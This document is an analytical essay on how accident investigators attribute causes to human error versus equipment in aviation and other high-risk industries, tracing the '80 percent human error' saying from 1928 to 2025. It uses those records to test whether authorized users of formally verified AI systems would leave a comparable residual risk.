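# Human and organizational error in aviation, nuclear and process-industry accident records, and whether AI users would leave a similar residual risk

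## The argument from accident records to AI users

Airlines, nuclear power stations and the process industry (refineries, chemical works and other plants that handle dangerous materials in bulk) investigate their serious accidents and record the causes. According to a well-known saying about these records, machines caused about 80 percent of accidents in the early days and people about 20 percent, and the figures have since reversed. Schilling's popular article *Air Disaster Scorecard* gives the modern figures as 20 percent technical problems and 80 percent human error.

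Specialists repeat the claim in more guarded forms. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe an "ironic reversal" in which the aircraft was once usually what killed the pilot, but some people now think the crew is deadlier than the aircraft. They cite an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents are due "at least in part" to human error. The *Human Factors Training Manual* of ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, puts the proportion at about three in four. A 2020 paper, *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach*, reports that people play a part in more than 60 percent of flight accidents, more than 80 percent of petrochemical accidents and more than 90 percent of accidents at nuclear plants. The claim still has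 to be tested, beginning with the aviation records since 1928.

Some people now apply the saying to artificial intelligence. Computer scientists can prove mathematically that some software meets its specifications. According to this argument, if AI systems were built on such software, their machinery would fail as rarely as a modern airliner's, and most of the remaining harm would come from authorized users. The argument combines several claims, and some of its terms, especially "human error", change meaning in the course of it.

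### Operators, users and their errors

An *operator* is a trained person who runs a machine or plant in real time, such as a pilot landing an airliner or a control-room worker watching a reactor's pressure. An *authorized user* is anyone with legitimate access to an AI system, whether or not they have been trained to use it. A pharmacist whose hospital login lets them tell an AI system to order drugs is an authorized user, and so is a temporary worker who received the same kind of login this morning.

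Safety researchers commonly sort people's mistakes into active and latent errors, a distinction that the psychologist James Reason made standard. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguishes *active errors*, which have an immediate bad effect, from *latent errors*, which can lie dormant for a long time until some other event exposes them. Front-line workers such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff usually make the active errors. *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a reference page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the examples of pushing the wrong button and ignoring a warning light. Designers, senior executives, regulators, managers and maintenance staff are the most likely to make latent errors, because they work at a distance from the controls. For example, an engineer might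 wire a valve's indicator light so that it shows the wrong position, and perhaps nobody will notice until an operator has to rely on the light.

AHRQ credits Reason with coining the two terms, though Reason's chapter *Latent errors and systems disasters* cites earlier work by Rasmussen and Pedersen. The 1990 paper uses the word "failures" rather than "errors" and includes deliberate rule-breaking among them. Boeing's *Maintenance Event Decision Aid (MEDA) User's Guide* (2022), a manual for investigating maintenance mishaps, distinguishes errors, which are unintentional departures from the expected action, from violations, which are intentional. This distinction matters for AI users too, because someone who knowingly skips a check before approving an AI system's work has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense, though they may have had an understandable reason.

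Reason's account of the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* includes both kinds of error. The active error was leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with the bow doors open. It was made by an overworked, short-staffed crew whose managers pressed hard for a punctual run to Dover. According to Reason, the official inquiry treated the crew as "inheritors" of defects that poor design, conflicting goals and bad management had already created.

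The short crew and the tight schedule are examples of an *organizational factor*, a condition that a company or regulator sets, such as staffing, procedures or oversight, and that contributes to an accident. Boeing's guide gives a smaller example, in which a technician refitting a nose wheel makes the error of leaving out a spacer. The organizational factor was a staff shortage, which led to eight hours of overtime and left the technician tired after only five hours of sleep.

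Reason also explains how executives' decisions can lead to unsafe acts by workers. Executives divide money, people and time between production and safety. They tend to favour production, because its results come quickly and are easy to interpret, while money spent on safety has uncertain returns and mostly negative feedback. Line managers then turn these decisions into thin rosters, poor schedules or inadequate training. Workers end up hurried, tired or unaware of a hazard, and commit unsafe acts of too many kinds to list in advance. Most of these acts do no damage, because some defence catches them. An accident happens when several weaknesses coincide, each necessary but none sufficient. On this account, preventing a repeat of the last unsafe act does little, because the same conditions will soon produce a different one.

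### Proofs, safety cases and what remains

The other terms concern the AI side, and the hospital example can illustrate them all. Suppose a small program, called a gate, sits between the AI system and the drug supplier and passes on an order only if it carries a pharmacist's approval.

A *component proof* is a mathematical demonstration that one part of a system meets its written specification under stated assumptions. For the gate, the proof might show that no order gets through without an approval, whatever the AI system sends, assuming that the computer runs the program correctly and nobody has stolen a pharmacist's login. The proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do, but it applies only to the gate.

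A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital's safety case might argue that the ordering system is safe enough for restocking ordinary medicines. The proof would be one piece of evidence, along with test results and whatever the hospital knows about how carefully its pharmacists read the orders they approve.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains when the stated protections work as intended. Suppose a hurried pharmacist approves an order for ten times the right quantity. The gate passes the order, as its specification requires, and the proof remains sound. The chance of such an approval is residual risk. If the gate crashed and let an unapproved order through, that would be a failure of the protection, not residual risk.

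### The argument in four premises

The argument concerns the *human share*, the percentage of accidents, or of listed causes, that investigators put down to people rather than equipment. It has four premises:

1. As machines became reliable, people came to dominate the accident record.
2. That human share reflects the real causes of accidents, not counting habits.
3. Component proofs do not reach those causes.
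4. Authorized users stand to AI systems as operators stood to aircraft and plants.

Therefore, once AI systems have proved components, the mistakes of their authorized users will form a residual comparable to the one that operators left.

Premise 1 is a claim about history. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), a review of the models that engineers use to check people and machines together, says only that more reliable aircraft have "highlighted" crew error as a major cause of incidents, which does not mean that crew error has become more common. The human share of accidents can rise while the number of human-caused accidents falls, as the pilot Albright (2015) points out in *Accident Rates* to those who think the reversal shows that pilots have become worse. The word "people" in premise 1 is also ambiguous. Shappell and Wiegmann complain that some would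 treat human error and pilot error as the same thing. If "people" includes designers, mechanics and managers, premise 1 could be true even if operators account for a modest part of the record, and premise 4 compares AI users with operators.

Premise 2 is about *attribution*, the investigator's decision about which causes to name and how to classify them. AviationPros' *Recommit to Addressing Your Human Error*, a trade article, discusses the claim that human error accounts for 80 percent of maintenance events and offers two explanations for why the figure has stayed so steady. The first is that newer aircraft break less often, so a failed part seldom causes a major event. The second is that investigators have become better at finding human causes, some of which they may once have classified differently. The first explanation supports the argument. If the second is right, part of any change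 in the record comes from changes in how investigators identify and classify causes. Both can be true, in which case the dispute is over how much each contributes.

The recorded cause also depends on where the investigator stops asking. In the case of the missing spacer, an investigator who stops at the first answer will record a technician's error, and one who keeps going will record understaffing. Both entries raise the human share, since neither cause is equipment, but they point to different remedies. Shappell and Wiegmann liken blaming the crew without looking further to telling patients that they are "sick". Similarly, Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's council, said in a 2001 speech that human error should become "a warning flag for regulators and managers"; ICAO's *Human Factors Guidelines for Aircraft Maintenance Manual* (2003) prints the passage as its preface.

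Figures also change as people repeat them. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) reports that the US traffic safety agency attributed 94 percent of crashes to driver error, and that others took this to mean human error causes 94 percent of serious accidents. Anyone defending premise 2 would have to show that the aviation, nuclear and process-industry figures have not changed in a similar way, or that the changes are too small to matter.

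Premise 3, which moves from accident history to software, fits active errors well but latent errors only in part, though it looks the safest of the four. No proof about the gate can show whether a pharmacist's order is wise. But if "those causes" include latent errors, they include designers' mistakes, and a proof can rule out a programmer's mistake in the gate's code. Defending premise 1 by counting designers among the "people" therefore makes premise 3 harder to defend.

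The analogy in premise 4 fits some AI users better than others. Reason noted in 1990 that automation had left many operators remote from the processes they nominally governed, with little to do for much of the time except monitor. That describes fairly well a person who approves an AI system's work all day. Other authorized users are very different. They may have no training, procedures or supervisor, and may use the system only twice a month to draft a letter. The analogy can also support a conclusion that the people who rely on it don't want. In Reason's account, operators mostly trigger accidents whose conditions others have created. If authorized users are in the same position, a good part of what gets blamed on them will have started with the companies that design AI systems and the hospitals and firms that install them.

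### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"A comparable residual" can mean two different things. The weak conclusion is that some user risk remains even after the components are proved. This follows if component proofs leave some user mistakes possible and users sometimes make them, as the example of the hurried pharmacist shows. It doesn't depend on the history of aviation, and it would hold even if the saying about 80 and 20 percent were entirely false. It still means that a safety case based only on component proofs is incomplete wherever a user's mistake could do serious harm.

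The strong conclusion is that mistakes by authorized users make up most of the remaining risk. This requires all four premises and a fifth that usually goes unstated, that everything else has become reliable too. A component proof covers only one part, under stated assumptions. The hospital might have a perfect proof about its gate but none about the AI model that composes the orders, and the gate's specification might be poor. Harm from those sources would also be residual risk, and the pharmacist would not have caused it. The saying about aviation depends on aircraft as a whole having become dependable, which is a much stronger condition than any one part being sound.

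On Reason's own account of the remaining risk, the strong conclusion that users cause it does not follow directly from the premise that machines rarely fail. Reason argued that by 1990 many high-risk technologies were largely protected against single failures, whether of a component or a person. The greatest danger left was the slow build-up of latent failures in organizations and their management. Reason called these "residual problems" and wrote that they "do not belong exclusively to either the machine or the human domains".

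Which conclusion is right affects where the hospital should put its effort. If the strong one is right, another proof about the gate would help little, and the hospital would do better to train its pharmacists or install an *engineered limit*. This is a device or software rule that blocks an action whatever the user asks for, such as a cap on the quantity in any one order. If only the weak one is right, the hospital knows that its pharmacists will sometimes approve bad orders, but not whether that risk is larger than the risk from the unproved model behind the gate.

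## Share of accidents and rate of accidents

The saying about 80 and 20 percent leaves out how many accidents there were. To put the number back, let *m* be the rate of accidents that machines cause and *h* the rate of accidents that people cause, both per million flights, and suppose for now that every accident has exactly one cause. The human share is then

*h* / (*h* + *m*)

An invented airline industry starts with 8 machine-caused accidents and 2 human-caused ones per million flights, so the human share is 20 percent. Decades later the machine rate is down to 0.2 and the human rate to 0.8, so the human share is 80 percent. The shares have reversed, as in the popular saying, yet the rate of human-caused accidents has fallen by 60 percent. Their share rose only because the machine rate fell further, by 97.5 percent.

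Dividing the formula through by *h* gives 1 / (1 + *m*/*h*), so the share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. In the example that ratio goes from 4 to 1/4, and any other history that moves it by the same amount produces the same reversal:

| History | Machine rate *m* | Human rate *h* | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Machines and people both improve | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
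| Only machines improve | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Machines stay the same, people get much worse | 8 | 32 | 40 | 80% |

Flying is forty times as dangerous in the last row as in the second, and the human share is identical.

The share of accidents blamed on crews can also stay the same while the accident rate changes. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992), by a Boeing safety engineer, reports that investigators blamed flight crews for 70 to 77 percent of hull losses (accidents that destroy the aircraft) throughout the first thirty years of jet airliners. The accident rate fell greatly over that time, so the rate of crew-caused accidents must have fallen roughly in proportion. Because percentages add up to 100, a drop in one share also raises the others. Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, prefer rates for this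 reason. In their US data, pilot-error mishaps fell from 14.2 to 8.5 per 10 million flights while the total rate hardly changed.

### When machines stop failing

If *h* stays at 0.8 while *m* keeps shrinking, the human share rises to nearly 99 percent at *m* = 0.01 and 100 percent at *m* = 0. The total rate falls towards 0.8, the human rate, and can go no lower however much anyone spends on the machines.

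As technical failures disappear, the share of accidents caused by people goes to 100 percent, however low the rate of those accidents. This would be true even if people caused only 0.8 accidents per billion flights. If a hospital's AI ordering system never malfunctioned, the hospital would trace every remaining bad order to a pharmacist, whether pharmacists approved one every week or one every century.

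People have a dominant share of accidents when they cause most of those that remain. Whether they are a dominant risk depends on how many accidents they cause, compared with the other dangers that could be worked on. In the invented industry, people caused 20 percent of 10 accidents per million flights at the start, or 2 per million, and 80 percent of 1 accident per million at the end, or 0.8 per million. If the accidents were equally severe, those caused by people killed two and a half times as many per flight at the start, when people's share was smaller.

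In real accident records too, a group with a smaller share of accidents can have a higher accident rate. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Global Fatal Accident Review 2002 to 2011* (2013) covers 250 fatal accidents worldwide. Passenger flights account for 57 percent of them and cargo flights for 31 percent, but the fatal accident rate per flight was eight times as high for cargo because there were far fewer cargo flights. In epidemiology, Saracci and Vineis (2007) warn in *Disease proportions attributable to environment* that a cause with a small share of a common disease may produce more illness per person than one with a large share of a rare disease.

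The share can still help someone decide what to work on first. In the later state of the invented industry, halving the human rate would prevent 0.4 accidents per million flights, while halving the machine rate would prevent only 0.1, so human error would come first if both were equally easy to halve. Saracci and Vineis object to ranking causes for action by their shares because a share doesn't show whether a cause can be removed in practice. The strong conclusion about AI, that users' mistakes will make up most of the remaining risk, is a claim about a share, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on its ordering system needs to know the rate.

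### Accidents that need both a fault and a mistake

The formula so far assumes that every accident has one cause, but few serious accidents do. *Causes of Incidents and Accidents* (National Research Council, 1998) reports that investigators of some American hull losses found just under four links in the chain of events on average, and up to 20. In one crash, an official commission counted at least ten factors, and removing any one of them would have prevented the crash.

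Epidemiologists describe disease much as Reason describes accidents. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) call a complete set of conditions that produces a disease a *sufficient cause*, and each condition in the set a *component cause*. Similarly, if an accident happens because a warning light fails and the operator skips the manual check that would have revealed the problem, either a working light or the manual check would have prevented it.

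Let *p* be the rate of accidents that need only a person's mistake, *e* the rate of those that need only an equipment fault, and *b* the rate of those that need both. Ending all mistakes would lower the accident rate by *p* + *b*, and ending all faults would lower it by *e* + *b*. Both reductions include *b*, so their shares of the total rate add up to more than 100 percent. The excess is *b* / (*p* + *e* + *b*), the proportion of accidents that needed both.

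Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give a medical example in which 35 people fall ill, 21 of them only because they both smoked and were exposed to asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 percent. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent (misprinted as 61 in the paper). The two percentages can add up to 157 because the 21 cases that required both exposures are counted in each.

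*Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) counted a deficiency as a cause if the accident would not have occurred without it. A specialist team investigated 420 accidents in an Indiana county in depth, and cited human factors as certain or probable causes in 92.6 percent, the road environment in 33.8 percent and the vehicle in 12.6 percent. These shares add up to 139 percent because an accident can have more than one cause. Treat and colleagues stress that engineering could still prevent many of the accidents in the 92.6 percent. For example, they suggest radar-triggered brakes for drivers who fail to notice that the car in front is slowing. They add that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had treated such brakes as normal equipment.

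Joint causes also change the floor. When equipment stops failing, *e* and *b* both go to zero, so the total falls to *p*. Accidents involving a mistake drop from *p* + *b* to *p* even if people make just as many mistakes, because mistakes no longer combine with equipment faults to cause accidents.

This could account for nearly all the human improvement in the first example. Suppose the starting human rate of 2 included 0.8 accidents that needed only a mistake and 1.2 that also needed a fault, and investigators blamed people for all of them. If faults became 97.5 percent rarer, the accidents that needed both would fall in proportion, from 1.2 to 0.03. The recorded human rate would then drop from 2 to 0.83, even though nobody had become more careful.

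### Ten accidents, counted two ways

Investigators who list several causes per accident can count by accident or by cause. Here are ten invented accidents, with the number of mistakes and equipment faults an investigator listed for each. Every listed item was necessary for its accident.

| Accident | Mistakes listed | Equipment faults listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
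| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **12** |

Mistakes feature in 8 of the 10 accidents, so the human share counted by accident is 80 percent. Equipment faults feature in 7, or 70 percent. The shares add up to 150 percent because five accidents required both a mistake and an equipment fault. Counted by cause, mistakes are 8 of 20 entries, so the human share is 40 percent and equipment faults make up the majority.

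The count by accident is the number of accidents that would not have happened if no one had made a mistake. The count by cause is harder to interpret because it depends on how finely the investigator divides the causes. If the investigator of accident 3 split one botched landing into five separate errors, the human share by cause would rise from 8 out of 20 to 12 out of 24, or 50 percent, while the share by accident would stay at 80 percent. Two people can also differ on both counts. In *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, Johnson and Holloway used the same 27 reports, but one found 31 human-error causes in 18 accidents and the other found 33 in 22.

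Many published figures instead assign each accident a single primary cause. The shares then add up to 100 percent, but only because somebody has decided which cause to assign to the joint accidents. Weener explains that in aviation the crew is the last link in the chain, and investigators generally name it as the primary cause when it fails to prevent an accident that they think it should have prevented. Classifying accidents 4 to 8 this way gives shares of 80 percent human and 20 percent equipment. Assigning those five to equipment instead gives 30 percent human and 70 percent equipment.

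The UK Civil Aviation Authority published both primary-cause and all-cause figures for its 250 accidents. By primary cause, the group it labels "airline", which consists mostly of flight-crew errors, accounts for 52 percent of accidents and airworthiness for 13 percent, a ratio of four to one. When the Authority counted every cause, an average of 3.6 per accident, 66 percent of accidents had at least one airline cause and 38 percent at least one airworthiness cause, a ratio below two to one. The Authority had too little information to name a primary cause for 26 percent of the accidents, and if those are excluded, the airline group's share by primary cause rises from 52 to 70 percent. The airworthiness group includes maintenance mistakes as well as machine failures.

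The cleanest remedy is to sort accidents by the combination of causes they needed, so that the shares add up to exactly 100 percent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, a 2023 paper, sorts illnesses with several causes this way. Of the ten accidents, 30 percent needed only mistakes, 20 percent needed only faults and 50 percent needed both. This also gives the floor directly, since three of the ten would still have happened with perfect equipment.

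### What a rising share can show

Premise 1 is that people came to dominate the accident record as machines became reliable. If investigators used the same counting rule throughout, a rising human share is good evidence for a weaker version of this, that machine-caused accidents became rarer relative to human-caused ones. It is not evidence that people made more mistakes or that they still cause many accidents. If the counting rule changed, the human share could rise even though the accidents stayed the same, as it does in the ten-accident example when the joint accidents move from the equipment column to the human one.

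Testing any stronger claim requires rates, which depend on both the number of accidents of each kind and the *exposure*, the amount of activity that could have produced them. Accident counts alone are not enough. For example, Weener projected that a growing jet fleet could have five more accidents a year by 2005 even if the rate per flight kept falling gradually.

Accident rates also depend on the measure of exposure. Baker and colleagues divide by flights rather than hours flown, because aircraft spend most of their hours at high altitude, where mishaps are uncommon. In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's figures, turboprops had four times the fatal accident rate of jets per flight and nine times the rate per hour. Nuclear plants need a different unit, usually the reactor-year, so their accident rates cannot be compared directly with aviation rates.

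Finally, a percentage means little when it is based on only a few accidents. The National Research Council found that the share of hull losses worldwide with maintenance as the primary cause was more than three times as high in the ten years to 1996 as over the whole period since 1959. The ten-year figure was based on three accidents, and there would have been no increase if investigators had chosen a different primary cause for two of them.

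## Pilots and airlines in aviation accident records since 1928

If people came to dominate the aviation record only as aircraft became reliable, investigators in the early decades should have blamed aircraft for most accidents. Officials and researchers published figures on accident causes from the late 1920s on, and in all the early figures below, the share blamed on aircraft is well below 80 percent.

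### The 1920s and 1930s

*Growing Safer* (1930), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Evening Post*, summarized a *Harper's Magazine* article by Charles Murphy, who had led a well-known rescue flight in 1928. Murphy reported on a recent study of accidents in the United States and abroad. The study attributed about 20 percent of accidents to structural and engine failures, 11 percent to weather, poor visibility and darkness, and at least 50 percent to human failure, meaning careless or incompetent flying. The share attributed to mechanical failure was already close to the figure in today's popular saying.

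Murphy doubted that pilots deserved all of this blame. Of the 1,132 aeroplane accidents in the United States in 1928, well over 800 involved spins, stalls, landings or take-offs. Aircraft of the time lost lift and control below a fairly high minimum speed, so a pilot who slowed too much near the ground had no room to recover. Murphy argued that designers should rebuild any plane that was unsafe for an average pilot to fly.

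The best early figures for airlines come from Humphreys, Edgerton and colleagues (1938), in *Preliminary Analysis of Accidents in Scheduled Air Commerce*, a confidential paper for the US Bureau of Air Commerce. They reviewed 112 accidents on scheduled airlines between January 1934 and February 1938, leaving out many minor ones, and gave each accident one direct cause:

| Direct cause | Accidents | Share |
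|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 64 | 57% |
| Aircraft, including engines, accessories and radio | 35 | 31% |
| Maintenance crews | 5 | 4% |
| Other | 8 | 7% |

Aircraft failures accounted for a much smaller share of the fatal accidents. Humphreys and colleagues attributed at least 3 of the 28 to them, or about 11 percent. Engines and landing gear failed fairly often in the 1930s, but these failures usually damaged the aircraft without killing anyone.

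Assigning only one cause to each accident also hid other contributing causes. Engine or propeller failures were the direct cause of 21 accidents and contributed on 18 other occasions. If those were 18 further accidents, all attributed to people or to "other", equipment played a part in 53 of the 112, or 47 percent. Dispatchers, who cleared flights to leave, received no direct blame because the pilot always made the final decision on whether to go. But poor judgment by dispatchers contributed to at least 20 of the accidents, and some pilots complained that dispatchers had pressed them to fly in doubtful conditions for the company's convenience.

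The paper argued that aircraft had changed faster than crews could adjust. For the paper, an airline pilot with more than 12,000 hours listed 87 duties that the two pilots had besides handling the aircraft. These included reporting to the company by radio, calculating the wind, copying engine readings into a log and balancing the mail forms before each stop. On airlines without stewardesses, the co-pilot might also leave the cockpit to serve meals. If this is right, newer and more demanding aircraft were causing some of the pilots' mistakes, and the pilots' large share did not emerge because machines had stopped failing.

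Woodward's *Aviation Insurance*, an actuarial paper of the time, quoted a very different figure for the same airlines. In the Bureau's own statistics for 1937, pilot errors caused only 18.2 percent of 50 airline accidents, and weather had the largest share, 25.4 percent. The pilot figure is the only early one here that resembles the "20 percent human" of the saying. Even so, aircraft and all other causes together account for at most 56 percent.

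One agency arrived at both 57 and 18 percent for pilot error. The samples differ, since Humphreys and colleagues kept only 19 accidents from 1937, but the counting rules differ more. The Bureau must have divided single accidents among several causes, because 18.2 percent of 50 accidents would be 9.1 accidents for pilot error, and the weather's share would be 12.7. The fractions probably come from the method that NACA, the government's aviation research committee, published in 1928. Humphreys and colleagues assigned each accident to a single cause, and their table had no column for weather, although the weather was bad in 21 of their 28 fatal accidents. They would most likely have attributed a crash entirely to the pilot where the Bureau might have split it between a storm and the pilot who flew into it.

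The Bureau attributed 55.3 percent of 1,075 non-airline accidents in the second half of 1937 to pilot errors. Woodward used the contrast with the airlines to justify charging inexperienced pilots higher premiums. Two years later the Air Safety Board reviewed 195 non-airline accidents and found that better judgment or technique could have prevented most of them and that the pilot's inexperience was an important factor, according to *Air Safety Board Reports on 203 Aircraft Accidents*.

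Airline accident rates were high and unsteady in the 1930s. American airlines had 67 accidents in the first half of 1932, one for every 368,185 miles flown, according to *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933). Passenger-miles flown per passenger killed fell from 22 million in 1933 to 10 million in 1936, then rose to 82 million in 1939, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940). Two crashes accounted for all of the 1939 deaths, so one more fatal crash could have changed that year's figure a lot.

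### From the first jets to 2002

Official US figures for the 1960s use yet another method of counting. *An Analysis of Pilot Error-Related Aircraft Accidents* (Kowalsky, Masters and colleagues, 1974), a study for NASA, cites data from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. Between 1964 and 1969 the NTSB listed the pilot as one of the causal factors in 58 percent of fatal airline accidents. In general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, it listed the pilot as at least partly responsible in as many as 83 percent of reported accidents.

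The 58 percent nearly matches the 57 percent of the 1930s, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two figures were counted differently. The NTSB counted any accident in which the pilot was one factor among several, while the earlier figure covers only accidents charged to the pilot alone. Other things being equal, the looser rule should produce a larger share, so the pilot's part in airline accidents had, if anything, shrunk. The comparison is weak, though, because one figure covers only fatal accidents and the other covers accidents of all kinds.

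Kowalsky and colleagues describe how "pilot error" could become a default finding. When a part breaks, investigators can usually trace the failure and name the cause with some confidence. When they find no significant broken part, and many circumstances combined to produce the accident, they frequently record pilot error as the primary cause. More reliable parts would then raise the share of accidents attributed to pilots, for reasons that have little to do with what pilots did.

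Weener reported that 70 to 77 percent of jet airliner hull losses worldwide were attributed to the crews, a share that had been large from the beginning. Shappell and Wiegmann's estimate of 70 to 80 percent is similar.

In Boeing studies that Flight Safety Foundation (2002) cites, maintenance was the primary cause of 3 percent of hull losses and a contributing factor in about 10 percent, so counting only primary causes can leave out much of its role.

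The clearest evidence of a trend comes from Johns Hopkins University, and it runs against the saying. Baker and colleagues had one experienced commercial pilot read and code the NTSB reports on 558 US airline mishaps between 1983 and 2002, so the coding rule did not change along the way. They divided the twenty years into four periods:

| Period | Mishaps involving pilot error | Rate with pilot error | Rate without pilot error |
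|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–87 | 42% | 14.2 | 19.8 |
| 1988–92 | 36% | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| 1993–97 | 31% | 10.9 | 24.2 |
| 1998–2002 | 25% | 8.5 | 25.2 |

The rates are per 10 million flights. Both the share and the rate of pilot-error mishaps fell by 40 percent. Using the NTSB's own coding, Li and colleagues had earlier found that pilot error was a probable cause of 34 percent of airline crashes between 1983 and 1996, which is consistent with the middle of this range.

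Most of the improvement came from better decisions. Mishaps involving poor decisions fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per 10 million flights, and the largest group of these, mishaps involving poor decisions about weather, fell from 4.6 to 1.1. Mishaps involving poor cooperation within the crew fell from 2.8 to 0.9. Mishaps involving carelessness, such as skipping an item on a checklist, showed no trend. Baker and colleagues think that cockpit displays helped pilots avoid storms and know exactly where they were, and that training in teamwork helped too. If they are right about the displays, better equipment reduced pilots' mistakes as well as part failures.

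As the pilots' share of mishaps fell, part of the human contribution may have moved from the cockpit to the apron. While pilot-error mishaps declined, mishaps to aircraft standing still rose from 2.5 to 6.0 per 10 million flights, and mishaps during pushback from the gate rose from none to 3.1. Baker and colleagues suspect that ground staff and air traffic controllers had a hand in many of these. Airports were handling more flights without much more space.

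The study also found pilot error in only 32 percent of the mishaps over the whole twenty years, well below the 70 to 80 percent figures. Mechanical failure played a part in 21 percent and clear-air turbulence in 25 percent. The sample includes cases in which turbulence injured passengers or jet blast knocked over workers, which a count of destroyed aircraft would mostly exclude. Pilot error was present in 64 percent of the mishaps during landing but only 9 percent of those with the aircraft standing still. The human share for the same airlines in the same years can therefore be high or low, depending on which events are counted.

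### Where the 80/20 saying came from

People often cite a 2007 article in Boeing's magazine *AERO* as the source of the saying. But Boeing's accident statistics could not have supplied the first half of the claim, the 80 percent attributed to machines. Boeing's annual *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) begins with the jets of 1959, when commercial aviation was already decades old. Boeing's data for the jet age, as Weener reported them, also show no reversal.

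The second half of the claim was easier to support. Its figure of 80 percent is at the top of Shappell and Wiegmann's range and slightly above Weener's, and it is plausible for hull losses if "human error" includes errors by mechanics and controllers as well as pilots.

The saying became harder to check in the same year. Boeing's *2006 Statistical Summary* (July 2007) dropped some charts because the information behind them "is not regularly reported to Boeing", and the company did not want to publish anything inaccurate or incomplete. These were probably the charts of primary causes, since Boeing was still compiling those figures around 2002 and the current edition has no chart of them. If so, Boeing stopped publishing the only regular source for the modern figure at about the time people began attributing the saying to Boeing.

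Other figures of about 80 percent in aviation safety measure different things. Boeing's maintenance guide estimates that management controls 80 to 90 percent of the factors contributing to technicians' errors and violations. The same guide reports a re-analysis by US Navy captain John Schmidt and colleagues of 470 cases that the Navy had already classed as maintenance problems. About 80 percent involved an error by a maintainer and about 40 percent a violation. None of these figures is a percentage of all accidents, but a reader who remembers only "80 percent" and "human error" could easily confuse them.

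Machines may have caused 80 percent of accidents in the first years of powered flight, before the tabulations described here. Engines often stopped in that period. Defending the saying would require a count from those years, with a stated sample and rule for assigning causes. Even if such a count supported it, the reversal would have been over by the late 1920s, long before aircraft became reliable by modern standards.

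### The accidents of 2025

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's large airlines, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal. Fatal accidents fell from an average of one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.16 for North Asian airlines, and turboprops had four times the accident rate of jets.

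Neither IATA nor Boeing now publishes a headline human share. In announcing the 2025 results, IATA reported that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of the accidents, and said that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. This is a latent condition that neither the crew nor the aircraft created. Boeing sorts fatal accidents by what happened, using categories that an international team drew up. Over 2016–25 it counted 31 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets:

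| Type of event | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 6 |
| Running off the runway, landing short or hard landing | 6 |
| Failure of an engine or another system or component | 5 |
| Collision with a vehicle, aircraft or person on a runway | 3 |
| Ground handling | 2 |
| Nine other types, one each | 9 |

Five of the 31 accidents, or 16 percent, involved a failed component, but the other 84 percent cannot all be attributed to people, so these figures do not confirm the saying. Those 26 accidents include a bird strike, an encounter with turbulence and a case of icing. The term "loss of control" describes what the aircraft did, not whether a pilot, an instrument or a piece of software started it. The five component failures were not all purely mechanical either. One was the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, in which design decisions played a large part.

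Three accidents of 2025 show what such categories can and cannot settle.

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing 64 people on the jet and 3 on the helicopter. Boeing's one-line entry categorizes the accident as a midair collision. Most analysts would attribute such a collision to human causes unless an instrument had misled someone. But the people responsible could be either crew, the controllers, or the officials who decided where helicopters may fly near an airport, and only the crews and controllers are operators. If the investigators' main finding concerned the route layout, the accident would raise the share attributed to humans but provide little evidence about how often operators make fatal mistakes.

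Air India flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 others. When Boeing published its summary in April 2026, the international group that assigns accident categories still classified the crash as "unknown or undetermined". Boeing's rules exclude accidents with that label, so the year's deadliest crash is missing from its figures. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board aircraft in 2025, while IATA, which includes the Air India crash and turboprops, counts 394. Such gaps can last for years. Boeing only recently added a 2016 EgyptAir accident, after the group changed its label from unknown to fire.

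On 4 November the left engine of a UPS cargo plane, a 34-year-old MD-11, separated from the wing during take-off from Louisville. The aircraft crashed, killing the 3 people on board and 11 others. Of the three accidents, this one looks most clearly like an equipment failure, and a table that divided causes only between people and aircraft would list it under aircraft. But designers choose the engine mounts, regulators approve the inspection schedule and mechanics carry out the inspections. If investigators trace a separation to any of this work, the share of accidents attributed to people rises, although the crew had nothing to do with it.

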